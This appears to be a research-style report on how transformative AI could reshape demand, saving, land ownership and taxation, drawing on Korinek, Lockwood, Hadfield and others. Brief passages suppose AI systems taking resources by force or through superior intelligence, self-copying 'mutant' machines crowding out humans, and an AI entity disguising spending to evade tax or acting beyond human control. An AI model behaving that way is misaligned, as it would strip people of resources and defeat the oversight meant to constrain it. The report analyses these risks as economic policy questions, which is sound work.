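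That worry is reasonable in today's economy, where each additional machine adds less output than the last because the number of workers is fixed. In the two-good economy, investment yields a third per period however much the companies invest, so interest rates never need to approach zero. The worry applies again once energy runs short and new robots have nothing to do. Owners who want neither to consume nor to build would then be in the same position as the owners on Imas's island.

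Imas himself considers negative growth unlikely. It would require workers' share of income to fall very far, and rich people tend to find new things to want. Governments would also probably step in, for example with an investment fund that paid dividends to everyone. But Imas does expect weak demand to keep AI-driven growth towards the lower end of current forecasts.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, ask why firms would lay off their own customers if they could all foresee the lost sales. Suppose a worker costs $100 a day and AI does the same work for $30. A laid-off worker recovers 30 percent of the lost wage from a new job or from benefits, and workers spend half their income on this industry's products. Each layoff then saves the firm $70 a day and costs the industry $35 in sales. If seven equal firms share the market, the firm that lays off the worker loses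 only $5 of those sales, and its rivals lose the other $30.

Each firm therefore automates too much even from the owners' point of view. If the cost of fitting AI into the business rises steadily from nothing for the first task to $100 for the last, each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks, but the industry's total profit would be highest at 35 percent. A monopolist would stop at 35 percent because it would bear the whole loss of sales. More competition makes the problem worse, and so does more productive AI, since each firm automates partly to take customers from the others. No voluntary agreement holds, because each firm gains by breaking it.

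This account of how competition could lead to excessive automation is convincing, but it covers only one industry and one period. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write in their introduction of "boundless productivity and zero demand", but demand in their model never reaches zero because spending from outside the industry continues. In the basic version, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, and none of the money that firms pay for AI returns to the industry as sales.

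When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend some of their profits in the industry, the problem shrinks but never disappears, because each firm still bears only part of the loss of sales that its layoffs cause. With the numbers above, if owners spent half of their profits there, each firm would automate about 61 percent of its tasks instead of 65, still far more than the 35 percent that gives the industry its highest total profit. The trap applies to the part of the economy that serves people, such as restaurants and clothing, where layoffs plausibly reduce the industry's sales. It barely affects the part that serves machines. A company that makes mining robots, for example, never sold anything to the workers it lays off, so its industry loses almost no sales from the layoffs.

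Their theory is testable. Cheaper production should normally raise profits, so falling profits during mass layoffs would be evidence for the trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement is not yet large or fast enough for this to show up.

The demand argument reached a wide audience in February 2026 through *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a scenario from the investment research firm Citrini. It uses "ghost GDP" to mean output that appears in the national accounts but never becomes spending money for households. As Fortune (2026) describes the scenario, the crisis spreads to finance when AI coding agents let businesses drop expensive software subscriptions. Software companies owned by private equity funds then default on their loans, and private lenders get into trouble. Fortune objects that the argument assumes displaced wages will vanish permanently.

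The objection is correct as a matter of accounting. If firms sell the same output and pay less in wages, the difference becomes someone else's income, usually profit. The owners may spend that money, invest it in machines, or leave it idle, and only leaving it idle would shrink the economy. If they invest it, the output still has plenty of buyers, even though households don't consume it.

### Models in which saving dries up

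In another group of models, the danger is that owners consume too much. *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) concludes that smart machines could leave everyone worse off in the long run, because people without good jobs cannot buy what the machines produce. A shortage of saving causes the decline, although the conclusion sounds like Ford's argument.

As Imas explains the model, people live for two periods, each 30 to 40 years long. They work and save when young and live on their savings when old. Programmers write code, which combines with capital to produce ordinary goods. Other workers provide services that machines can't, called prayers in the model. When code begins to last longer, programmers are in great demand at first. Later, the stock of old code competes with them. A firm that already has an excellent chess program has little reason to pay for another. Programmers'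 wages fall, many of them move into services, and wages fall there too. Young people who earn less save less, and the economy gradually loses its capital.

In one simulation, young people have a propensity to save of only 0.2, and the durability of code rises from 0 to 0.7. National income first rises by 7.8 percent, then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level. The capital stock shrinks by 65 percent and wages by 25 percent. With a propensity to save of 0.85, the same change in technology makes people permanently better off.

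Similarly, *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) finds that better robots are more likely to harm young workers and later generations when saving is low. A small improvement can do harm even where a large one would help. *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda) shows that this harm can also occur without a separate service industry. More productive robots can lower the wages of the workers who compete with them and leave the economy with fewer robots and less output a generation later.

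The two kinds of collapse depend on opposite behaviour by people who live on capital. On Imas's island, the owners spend too little and invest nothing. In *Robots Are Us*, old people spend their savings and the young cannot afford to replace those savings. The self-investment scenario avoids both collapses by assuming that owners consume little and invest the rest in machines, so it is not evidence against the saving models. Those models may describe an earlier period, when much of the money for investment still comes from wages.

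Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study the passage from one situation to the other. Their model has three inputs: physical capital, human labour and "artificial labour". Artificial labour does the work of employees, but owners can buy and copy it like machines. Edhan and Hellman define the breakaway surplus as

B = saving from capital income + saving from artificial-labour income − the investment that continued automation requires

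When B is positive, automation can pay for its own continuation without any saving from workers. They call this automation breakaway.

Suppose output is 100, half of it goes to wages, workers save 10 percent of their income, and everyone else saves 40 percent. Workers then save 5 and the others 20. If continued automation requires 24, it can proceed only with workers' savings, and B is −4. Now suppose automation cuts wages to 25 and output to 95. Income from capital and artificial labour rises to 70, which yields 28 in saving. If the required investment is still 24, B is +4. Automation can therefore become able to continue without workers' savings while making the economy smaller, because it moves income to those who save more of it for this purpose. In the model, replacing people lowers output whenever the artificial labour is not yet productive enough.

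Breakaway may not last. In the simplest version of the model, automating a given amount of further work costs ten times as much when 1 percent of tasks remain as when 10 percent do. The extra saving has to keep up with this cost unless automation slows. Automating too fast before breakaway is also risky, because it destroys the wages that help pay for automation. Edhan and Hellman also point out that breakaway could come before full automation, since investment could stop depending on workers' savings while production still depended on their work.

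None of this means workers will necessarily be poor. If artificial labour is a weak enough substitute for human labour, having more of it raises workers' total income. Even near full automation, pay in the remaining jobs can hold steady or rise while the number of jobs shrinks. But the model assumes that the economy can sell what it produces, so it can't show whether demand would hold up as automation spreads.

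### Slumps during the transition

An economy that could run without human customers might still go through a deep slump while it was losing them, because household spending could fall faster than investment rose. Wages can disappear in a few years, while mines, power plants and robot factories take time to build.

In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model how automation could leave an economy short of demand. Automation raises what the economy could produce but moves income away from workers, who spend a larger share of their income. A central bank can turn the slump into a boom by cutting interest rates, although AI makes the trade-off between inflation and unemployment harder in the short run. Later, rates may reach zero, leaving the bank little room to cut further.

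Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026) of the Bank of Canada reach a similar result with a two-sector model in *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*. AI reduces the demand for labour in the short run, even when it helps workers with their tasks instead of replacing them. Since employers rarely cut wages, unemployment follows unless the central bank responds. But the central bank cannot help only the sector that AI has hit, because its interest rate applies to the whole economy.

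These models give much more support to Ford's fear of a slump during the transition than to the idea of a permanent collapse. Low interest rates work partly by making it cheaper to build data centres and robots, while people without wages cannot borrow to fund consumption. Payments to households would instead raise demand for food, housing and other things that people use. Either remedy could end the slump, but low interest rates would move the economy closer to one that runs without human customers.

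## Population models: humans and machines competing for land and energy

In the growth models, a shortage of land or energy limits how large a machine economy can become. People need the same land and energy for food, homes and heating, so a shortage also makes them compete with machines. Anton Korinek built a population model to study how people and machines would divide these scarce resources.

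The model revives an argument that the English economist Thomas Malthus made in 1798. Land is limited, so each additional farm worker adds less food than the last. If people multiply whenever they can afford to, the population grows until income is just enough to keep everyone alive. Better farming then increases the population without making people richer.

Industrialisation ended this in the countries that are now rich. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an article in the NBER Reporter, explains that machines and factories multiplied until labour became the bottleneck, which pushed wages up. Living standards in advanced economies have since grown about twentyfold. If AI removed that bottleneck, land could become the main limit again.

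The model comes from slides for a conference talk, *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018). Slides for two later talks restate and extend it. The slides give assumptions and results but no proofs, so they are weaker evidence than a full paper. The numerical example below uses Korinek's production formula with illustrative numbers.

### Two populations under the same rules

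Economists usually treat people as agents who have preferences, work and consume, and machines as objects that firms invest in. Korinek instead describes both as entities that supply work, absorb resources, and multiply or shrink depending on how much they absorb. He uses "absorption" to mean the resources that humans or machines use to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, such as a family's groceries or a data centre's electricity.

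One equation governs both populations:

L′ = G(x) × L

L is the size of the population now, L′ is its size one period later, and x is what each member absorbs. The growth function G(x) is the ratio of L′ to L, so the population grows by 2 percent if G is 1.02. The subsistence cost is the value of x at which G is 1 and the population stays constant. Korinek measures both populations in efficiency units, so growth can mean better machines or better-educated people as well as more of them.

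If a firm buys another robot whenever a robot earns more than its upkeep, the number of robots changes just as it would if robots were trying to multiply, even if they have no desires.

*The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) gives horses as an earlier example. Horses and people supported each other for centuries, until tractors made horses useless on farms and their numbers fell. Horses owned no land, so they had nothing to live on once their work was worth less than their feed. In this model, the most important fact about people is that they own land.

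### The frontier

Korinek works out which combinations of people and machines a fixed amount of land and energy can sustain permanently. The efficient combinations form a curve that he calls the dynamic Malthusian frontier. At any point on this curve, the economy could support more machines only by supporting fewer people, and vice versa.

The curve runs from the human maximum, the largest number of people the economy can sustain, to the machine maximum. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) interprets an economy's position between the two as reflecting who controls its resources.

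Unproductive machines are a burden on people, since each uses up more than it adds, and the human maximum then includes no machines at all. Productive machines add more than they use up, so an economy that contains some of them can support more people. Machines are worth keeping at the human maximum if

(1 − α) × A_m ÷ s_m > A_h ÷ s_h

where α is land's share of output, A_m and A_h are the productivity of one machine and one person, and s_m and s_h are their subsistence costs.

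Because of the term (1 − α), a machine can fail this test even if it is more productive than a person for the same upkeep. In a human-only economy at its population limit, the average person produces exactly what one person needs. An extra worker adds less than that average because the land doesn't grow with the workforce. People can still meet their needs because they also receive the rent from the land. A machine that owns no land has to cover its upkeep from its work alone.

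### One unit of land

In Korinek's simplest version, the economy makes a single good and output is

Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

where T is land, L_h is the number of people and L_m the number of machines. The work of people and machines simply adds together, so a machine can replace a person in any job.

Suppose there is one unit of land and its share of output is 0.3. Human productivity is 1, each unit of people needs 1 unit of output to subsist, and each machine needs 0.5 for maintenance. Without machines, this economy supports one unit of people, which could stand for a billion. It produces 1 unit of output, with 0.7 going to wages and 0.3 to rent. An extra machine adds output equal to 0.7 times its productivity and needs 0.5 for maintenance, so machines are worth keeping once their productivity exceeds about 0.71.

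If machine productivity is 10 and people own all the land, landowners profit from adding machines until the last one earns only its upkeep of 0.5. A person does a tenth of a machine's work and so earns a tenth as much. The human wage therefore falls to 0.05, a twentieth of what a person needs to live.

Yet output has risen from 1 to about 472, and 30 percent of that, about 142, is rent. Together with about 7 in wages, the rent supports 149 times the human-only population. If machines own the land instead, people have only their wages and die out. The table shows what happens when people and machines divide the land, with machine productivity at 10 throughout.

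| Share of land that people own | People | Machines | Output | People's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 149 | 650 | 472 | 32% |
| 50% | 117 | 1,260 | 746 | 16% |
| 10% | 32 | 1,960 | 1,012 | 3% |
| None | 0 | 2,170 | 1,086 | 0 |

The technology is the same in every row, so the outcomes differ only because of ownership. Output in the row with no people is more than twice that in the row with the most people, because machines that receive the rent use it to support more machines. Korinek concludes in his slides that an economy can function without human customers, and the growth models lead to the same conclusion.

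Korinek interprets the human maximum in two ways. In one, people own everything, including the machines. In the other, the machines are "emancipated but broke": nobody owns them, but they earn only their upkeep, so they cannot buy land. In this model, freeing the machines would not by itself harm people, but giving the machines the land would.

The model treats people as a single owner, which hides how badly people without land would fare. A person with no land earns 0.05 even if other people own all of it. Many people today own no land, either directly or through a pension fund, and they would depend on those who do. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an article about Korinek's work, describes a variant in which the richest people use technology to enhance themselves until they are effectively a separate species. Everyone else then competes with them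 for resources, much as people compete with machines in the original.

### The long-run result

Korinek then returns to an economy with many goods and supposes that machine productivity keeps growing. He concludes that human wages and human numbers both fall towards zero, with three exceptions:

1. People stay at the human maximum, which means that machines have no property rights over the scarce resources.
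2. Machines have no use for any of the scarce resources that go into the goods people consume.
3. Machines need something that only human labour can help produce.

The second exception looks unlikely to hold, since solar farms can occupy the same fields as wheat, and almost everything people consume takes energy. The third is more plausible. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) finds that wages may rise forever if there are always enough complex tasks that machines cannot yet do. This is consistent with the falling wage in the example, which assumes that machines can already do every job.

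The first exception protects the size of the human population but not wages. In the example, the wage at the maximum human population is 0.5 divided by machine productivity, so it falls towards zero as machines become more productive, and people live on rent.

It seems that human numbers can fall to zero only if people gradually lose their land. Suppose they permanently kept a tenth of the land and machine productivity doubled from 10 to 20. Rents would rise about fivefold, and that tenth would support 156 units of people instead of 32. Even if trade with machines somehow left them worse off, they could farm their own land as they did before machines existed.

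Korinek's September slides list several ways this could happen. Within the market, machines could accumulate resources because they are more productive or more patient. Outside it, they could use superior intelligence to extract rents, or take resources by force. Patience is perhaps the most plausible of these, and people could lose most of their land this way without anyone breaking a law or making an obviously foolish decision. If people paid for a little extra consumption by selling 1 percent of their remaining land each year to buyers who never sold, they would have 37 percent left after a century and 5 percent after three.

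### When land would run short

A limit that binds in 10,000 years would matter little to anyone now alive. Human population growth alone would eventually reach it, since a population growing by 1 percent a year would multiply by more than 10^43 over that time.

Machine growth could cause the economy to reach the limit much sooner. The sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface carries very roughly 5,000 times as much energy as people now use. An economy whose energy use grew by 3 percent a year would need all of it in about 290 years. At 22.5 percent, the growth rate of the AK economy that reinvests nine-tenths of its output, it would take 42 years. Food and housing would become expensive well before that, because crops cannot grow under a continuous layer of solar panels. More efficient machines or moving industry into space would delay these price rises.

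Many of the first shortages would be of things firms can build more of, such as power stations and grid connections. These shortages can raise prices sharply for years, but they are not Malthusian. Korinek's argument applies only to resources that nobody can produce, and the slides leave open the empirical question of how soon those become the main constraint.

The human side of the model adjusts much more slowly. At 1 percent growth a year, the population would take about 500 years to multiply 149-fold. If it instead stayed at one unit and people owned all the land, each person's income would be about 142 times subsistence. In most countries, people have also had fewer children as they have grown richer, the opposite of what Malthus expected. Korinek describes the version in which subsistence limits the human population as relevant to less developed countries.

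The Malthusian assumption is much more convincing for machines than for people, because firms copy software and build robots whenever it is profitable, and can do so in days or months. The prediction that machines will multiply until they barely cover their costs, lowering human wages as they do, is therefore considerably stronger than the prediction that people would multiply until they were poor.

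### What AI can own today

The outcome depends on ownership, and today an AI system generally cannot own anything in its own name. Gervais and Nay (2023) explain in *Ensuring AI-run businesses follow the law* that only persons can sign contracts or file lawsuits. AI systems are excluded because the law recognises only human beings and artificial persons such as companies.

A company might provide a way round this. Gervais and Nay point out that in some American states a limited liability company can exist without any human owner, for example after all its owners have died. The legislators probably weren't thinking of AI, but an AI system could run such a company. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the company could operate across the country even if only one state allowed this.

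Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, is considering a more deliberate version. Norm AI, which Nay now heads, announced the plan together with the state. According to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), the draft would let an "Artificial Intelligence Company" own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. An AI system would manage the company, which would need no directors or employees. It would still need a member, broadly like a shareholder, to supply its capital, and that member could be a human or another company. The legislature could consider the bill when it returns in January 2027, and the law would begin with a 30-month trial.

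Most of the public criticism is about liability. According to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, the member would be responsible for the company's debts only if it had left the company short of capital or used it to commit fraud or break the law. In TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*, House Oversight Committee chair James Comer warns that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless actions.

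What happens to the profits matters more to Korinek's argument. The member would own the company and could in principle take money out and spend it. But the AI manager could instead use the profits to buy land and power plants year after year, and a member who never intervened would own more and more without consuming any of it. Korinek treats today's technology corporations as early examples, which absorb large amounts of resources and accumulate wealth while their shareholders have very limited control. If the final law allowed one AI-run company to be the member of another, the human owner could become even more remote.

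Other states are moving in the opposite direction. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts bills in twelve states that would deny AI legal personhood, declare that it cannot be conscious, or both. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs. Ohio's bill would bar AI systems from owning property or holding a decision-making role in a company, according to Route Fifty's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). Missouri's would also stop them from serving as managers or directors, KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) reports.

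A ban on personhood alone would not stop AI systems from acting through companies, so the clauses on managers and directors matter more than they seem to. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that giving AI almost any rights, including through companies with no people in them, would gradually disempower humans. They want the law to require a human to control every AI system. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* is more cautious. It notes that personhood might let AI systems legally accumulate resources, but that some scholars think it would give them a reason to behave safely, and it advises lawmakers not to settle the matter yet.

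### Whether law could protect human ownership

To keep land in human ownership, courts must be able to identify buyers and enforce judgments. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that markets depend on rules of property, contract and identity that lawmakers designed for humans. People have birth certificates, and companies must register before they can sue. AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have no equivalent.

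Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways of making someone accountable for what an agent does. One is to register every agent to a human or company that is legally responsible for it. But existing law rarely holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control, and much of what an agent does in response to an instruction such as "go make $1 million" would be unforeseen. The other is to make the agent itself a legal person, as a corporation is. It would then need its own assets for a court to seize.

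Under the second approach, an agent that never lost in court could keep accumulating the assets it holds to pay damages, a risk that Korinek's model illustrates. A cap on what an agent may own would limit this, but would be hard to enforce against systems that can copy themselves.

Even secure ownership might not be enough. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than they should, and buyers cannot reliably tell them from normal ones. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. This can happen even if machines own no land, because prices no longer direct resources to the right machines. Since the result depends on mutants being hard to recognise, it is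 a practical argument for registering and inspecting AI agents.

The law protects people least when resources are taken by force. Korinek cites computer viruses as a present-day example of something that absorbs resources without owning them. Property rights have value only while someone is willing and able to enforce them. If AI systems did the work of police, soldiers and judges, people would depend on those systems to protect their land from other AI systems.

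### Richer people with a smaller share

Some people who favour property rights for AI reply that a growing AI population would enrich humans, because more workers, whether human or artificial, bring more inventions, larger markets and more opportunities to trade. They expect humans' share of total wealth to shrink but their absolute wealth to grow.

Korinek's own model supports this reply more than its gloomy title suggests. In the table, people who keep a tenth of the land receive only 3 percent of output, but that supports 32 times as many of them as the economy without machines. If their number stayed at one unit, each would have about 30 times subsistence. At that population, they would need only about 0.3 percent of the land to be as well off as before.

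Property rights would also somewhat limit the growth of the AI population. As land becomes scarce, its price rises until another machine is no longer profitable. This works only if whoever creates a machine bears its full cost. A developer who could profit from new AI agents and leave others to support or police them would create too many.

The reply is sound economics, but it assumes people can keep their remaining property while they become a tiny minority of owners. Wealth usually brings political influence. A population that receives 3 percent of output would rely on laws that the owners of the other 97 percent might prefer to change. People may also value having a say in the future for its own sake, which a high income would not give them.

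### Korinek's policy options

Korinek's September slides list three long-run policies, including a subsistence income, a regular payment that covers what people need to live. In the example economy where machines own all the land, keeping one unit of people alive would take less than a tenth of 1 percent of output, and Korinek notes that technology may lower the cost of subsistence further. But owning the land would give the same people 142 times as much as a bare subsistence income. The payments would also last only as long as a government could collect the money from machine owners and was willing to pay it out.

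Another option is a "human reservation", which gives people restricted property rights over some of the scarce resources. The slides don't specify the restriction. If people could rent the reserved land to machines but never sell it, they would not gradually lose it to more patient machines, and they would share in rising rents. The size of the reservation would matter less than whether it lasted, since even a tenth of the land would make people much richer than they were before machines.

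The last option is to steer technological progress towards machines that need human help, or machines that run on resources people have little use for, such as sunlight in orbit. That would make Korinek's second or third exception more likely to hold. It is probably the hardest of the three policies to keep up because it would have to bind every serious competitor, as would the caps on resource use that O'Neill and colleagues propose.

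## Tax models: how a government could draw revenue from AI-owned capital

A government needs revenue to pay people a subsistence income, and Korinek and Lockwood work out which taxes could provide it. They start with Stage 1, where people still consume most of the output, and then turn to Stage 2, where AI absorbs much of it. Their models can show which tax would serve people best if a government could enforce it, but they can't establish that enforcement is possible.

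### Taxes on wages

A tax on wages cannot raise more than the wages themselves. In practice it raises less, because people work fewer hours when they keep less of their pay. Korinek and Lockwood put the ceiling at

largest possible revenue ÷ output = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay. Suppose ε is 0.5, so that a 1 percent cut in take-home pay reduces hours by about half a percent. If workers receive two-thirds of income, the ceiling is 50 percent of output. If they receive a tenth, it is 9.5 percent, and if they receive a hundredth, it is about 1 percent. American governments now collect about 25 percent of output in taxes of all kinds. Once the labour share fell below about 29 percent, no tax on wages could raise that much by itself.

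Labour income can shrink as a share of output and still yield a lot of tax revenue if output grows enough. If output rose from 100 to 1,000 while labour's share fell to a tenth, a tax on labour income could raise at most 95. All American taxes together now raise 25 out of every 100 of output. But raising 95 would require a tax rate of about 95 percent on the people who still had jobs, while the owners of capital, who would receive nine-tenths of all income, paid nothing.

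### Taxes on consumption

For Stage 1, Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing what people buy. People pay for purchases out of wages or wealth, so the tax reaches both. Adding a 25 percent tax to all prices has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth.

A consumption tax also doesn't reduce the reward for saving, whereas a tax on the normal return does. Suppose savings earn 5 percent a year and the government takes a fifth of that. Someone who saves for ten years ends up with 9 percent less to spend than without the tax, and someone who saves for thirty years with 25 percent less. A consumption tax at a constant rate reduces what people can spend by the same fraction however long they save. This difference is the main reason economists usually advise against taxing the normal return.

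In an AK economy whose owners are human, the argument implies that the government could set a very high consumption tax and divide the revenue equally among everyone without weakening owners' incentive to invest. People would then consume almost the same amount, however unequal their wealth.

Real consumption taxes would stop well short of that, because people evade them and do more for themselves when goods become expensive. Korinek and Lockwood point out, for example, that a tax on goods makes buying a dishwasher less attractive relative to washing up by hand. The damage from such distortions grows roughly with the square of the tax rate, so a distortion that hardly matters at 10 percent could be serious at 200 percent. Taxing different goods at different rates would help somewhat. If the consumption tax still couldn't go high enough, Korinek and Lockwood would add a moderate tax on the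 return to capital.

A consumption tax fails in the self-investment scenario because there is too little consumption to tax. Replacing all American taxes today would take a rate of about 37.5 percent, but in the 10/90 economy, raising 25 from the 10 that people consume would take a rate of 250 percent. Human owners who wanted to keep consuming 10 could afford this, since they have another 90 in income, but they would have a strong incentive to shop abroad or have their companies own their houses and planes. An AI entity that buys nothing for human use would owe no tax, however high the rate.

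### Harvesting the capital

Then only the capital itself is left to tax. In Korinek and Lockwood's model of Stage 2, the AI entity that owns all the capital first spends as much as it chooses on its own purposes, and this spending is untaxed. The government then takes a fixed percentage of the rest each year and gives it to people, who have no other income. What remains is next year's capital.

The AI entity could stand for an industry with satisfied owners or for AI systems with aims of their own. Korinek and Lockwood also apply the model to a system that a government or charity runs for everyone's benefit.

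In the AK economy from the start of the report, capital of 100 yields 25 a year, so the entity has 125 at the end of the year. If it spends 5 on its own purposes, it has 120 left, which is growth of 20 percent before tax. A 4 percent tax on that capital raises 4.8 for people to consume, and the entity starts the next year with 115.2.

Korinek and Lockwood call this a tax on capital income, but their definition of output includes the capital that survives from the year before. The tax therefore falls on the whole 120, like an annual wealth tax, and a 4 percent rate takes about a quarter of the 20 percent return. If capital grew by 5 percent, the same rate would take 4.2 of every 5 units of growth. If it grew by less than about 4.2 percent, the tax would shrink the capital.

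Korinek and Lockwood find that the best tax rate is one minus people's discount factor, or 4 percent if the discount factor is 0.96. Their result depends on the assumption that doubling consumption is worth the same to everyone, so a rise from 10 to 20 is as good as a rise from 100 to 200.

Under that assumption, the fairest way to divide a resource between years is in proportion to each year's weight. This year has a weight of 1, next year 0.96, the year after about 0.92, and so on without end. These weights add up to 25, so this year's people should take one twenty-fifth of the stock, or 4 percent. When next year comes, it will have a weight of 1 out of 25 in turn, so its people should take 4 percent of what remains.

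The growth rate does not affect the result, because two effects cancel exactly under the doubling assumption. Faster growth is a reason to leave more capital in place, since each unit left produces more. But it also makes later generations richer, so an extra unit is worth less to them.

They don't cancel if extra consumption loses its value faster than that as people get richer. Korinek and Lockwood calculate one such case, with the same discount factor and the same growth of 20 percent, and the best rate rises to about 11 percent. The formula for this case is

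best rate = 1 − √(0.96 ÷ 1.2)

where 1.2 is the growth factor before tax. If capital grew by 50 percent a year instead, the best rate would be 20 percent, because people today would have even less reason to go without for the sake of much richer successors. Korinek and Lockwood describe cases of this kind as the empirically most relevant ones. The 4 percent figure is therefore more of a benchmark than a recommendation, and their own reasoning points to a higher rate.

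### Revenue now or revenue later

A government that charged 20 percent would collect 24 in the first year, five times as much as at 4 percent. But this would leave the entity with 96, less than it started with, so each later payment would be smaller than the one before.

| Yearly payment | 4% tax | 11% tax | 20% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.8 | 13.2 | 24.0 |
| 5th | 8.5 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| 10th | 17.2 | 23.9 | 16.6 |
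| 20th | 71 | 46 | 11 |
| 30th | 291 | 89 | 7 |

The 4 percent tax yields more from the tenth payment on and has yielded more in total by the seventeenth. After thirty years the difference is very large.

Someone who was seventy when the tax began, or a government with an election in four years, might still prefer the 20 percent rate. In the model with the doubling assumption, 20 percent is the best rate for people who value a benefit next year at only 80 percent of the same benefit this year. A government that starts at 4 percent can also raise the rate later, and its incentive to promise voters an increase will grow as the capital does.

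Subsistence costs, which the model leaves out, are another reason besides impatience to start with a higher rate. If people needed 10 a year to stay alive, a 4 percent tax would not cover it until the seventh payment, and people could starve before then. A sensible government would begin with a higher rate and lower it as the capital grew, but Korinek and Lockwood consider only constant rates.

### An AI that only reinvests

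The less the AI entity spends on itself, the more there is to tax, and over time this matters more than the tax rate. With capital of 100 and a 4 percent tax, the results are:

| Share of its resources the AI spends on itself | First payment to people | 30th payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 989 |
| 4% | 4.8 | 291 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 1.2 |

An AI that pursues only growth is therefore the best kind for people if they can tax it, but it leaves them with nothing if they can't. Under a tax, the same patience that would otherwise let machines gradually buy up people's land would amount to saving on people's behalf.

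Korinek and Lockwood apply the same logic to a charity that owns advanced AI and wants to benefit humanity. The charity should have the AI spend nothing on goals of its own, pay out 4 percent of its resources a year and reinvest the rest. That payout is slightly below the minimum of roughly 5 percent for American foundations.

The result for a taxed AI depends on the convenient assumption that the entity values its own spending in the same way as people value consumption, so it spends the same fraction of its resources whatever the tax rate. A different entity might respond to the tax by spending more on itself, which is tax-free. It could also disguise one kind of spending as the other, because a data centre that runs calculations of interest only to its owner looks much like one that designs better robots. Korinek and Lockwood point out that a government able to tax the entity's private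 spending should do so. This would remove the incentive to favour such spending, but an inspector would still have to tell the two kinds apart.

The model also has only one good, so the government can hand over 4.8 units of machine output and people can consume them directly. A real machine economy would produce chips, robots and electricity, which somebody would have to trade for food and housing or use to build farms and homes. At 4 percent of the capital, this seems manageable, but the arrangements would have to be in place before people depended on them.

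### Whether a government could collect the tax

Weinzierl asks why an AI beyond human control would "allow" people to tax it, but the model contains no answer. Its AI entity decides only how much to spend, and cannot hide its capital, move it abroad or refuse to pay. The harvesting result is therefore useful only where the government is stronger than the taxpayer, which is uncertain in the version of Stage 2 where AI systems are in charge.

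Weinzierl does not consider the tax very radical if human owners are in charge, since most countries already tax capital income despite the standard theory. He argues that they do so partly because taxes make the economic system seem legitimate to the people who live under it, as well as raising money. Owners of transformative AI would have gained so much that the case for taxing them would be stronger than it is for capital owners today. This is a good reason to expect voters to demand such a tax, but a weaker reason to expect owners to pay it. Owners value legitimacy mainly when they need other people's cooperation, and AI could do most of what they now need other people for.

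Existing corporate taxes would be a natural starting point, as Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge, because they already apply to legal entities that aren't human. But these taxes let firms deduct interest on their debts and, over time, the cost of their investments, which together exempt much of the normal return on investment from tax. If firms could deduct investments in full immediately, a company that put all its earnings into new machines would report no taxable profit, however fast it grew. Raising the tax rate would not bring in revenue from such a company, so the government would have to tax something else, such as the value of its machines.

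Companies can also move capital to avoid tax. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) describes how multinationals cut their taxes by transferring software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. Even if no capital moved, untaxed capital abroad could outgrow the taxed capital. Suppose half of all AI capital is in a country that does not tax it. If that half grows by 20 percent a year and the taxed half by 15.2 percent, the taxed share of the total falls from 50 to 23 percent in thirty years. The economy that taxes its capital might then have trouble protecting its tax base from the larger, untaxed one.

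Lobbying could undo the tax less visibly. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* predicts that capital owners would press for a basic income that grew more slowly than the capital behind it. A payment that began at 4.8 and rose by 5 percent a year would reach only about 20 by its thirtieth year, when the 4 percent tax would raise 291. The paper also notes that, for people within a country, it makes no difference whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems own the capital. Countries that import their AI could therefore face much of the Stage 2 problem even while humans still owned all the capital.

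In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the government pays the revenue out in equal amounts to everyone. Weinzierl doubts that a basic income would be enough for societies where hardly anyone has a job, and would rather subsidise work that people find meaningful, including new kinds of work in fields such as space development. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier research in which Korinek and a co-author argued against tying payments to work, unless working has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as friendships or political stability. Both sides could be right about different people, and neither position affects how the government should raise the money.

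The calculation also gives the AI entity's own aims no moral weight, which would be a mistake if AI systems could be better or worse off.

### Taxes on chips, robots and tokens

Most current proposals would tax something more visible than capital in general. Korinek and Lockwood sort them by what they really fall on:

| Proposal | What the government or public receives | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
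| Token tax on final users | Part of what people pay to use AI models | Stage 1 |
| Tax on robot or digital services | Part of what people pay for home robots, entertainment and the like | Stage 1 |
| Compute tax | Part of the value of chips and data centres | Mainly Stage 2 |
| Robot tax | A charge on each robot or on its value | Mainly Stage 2 |
| Rent tax | Returns above the normal one | Both stages |
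| Public wealth fund | Shares in AI companies | Before and during Stage 1 |
| Universal basic capital | Shares for every individual | Before and during Stage 1 |
| Windfall clause | A promised part of exceptional profits | Before Stage 1 |

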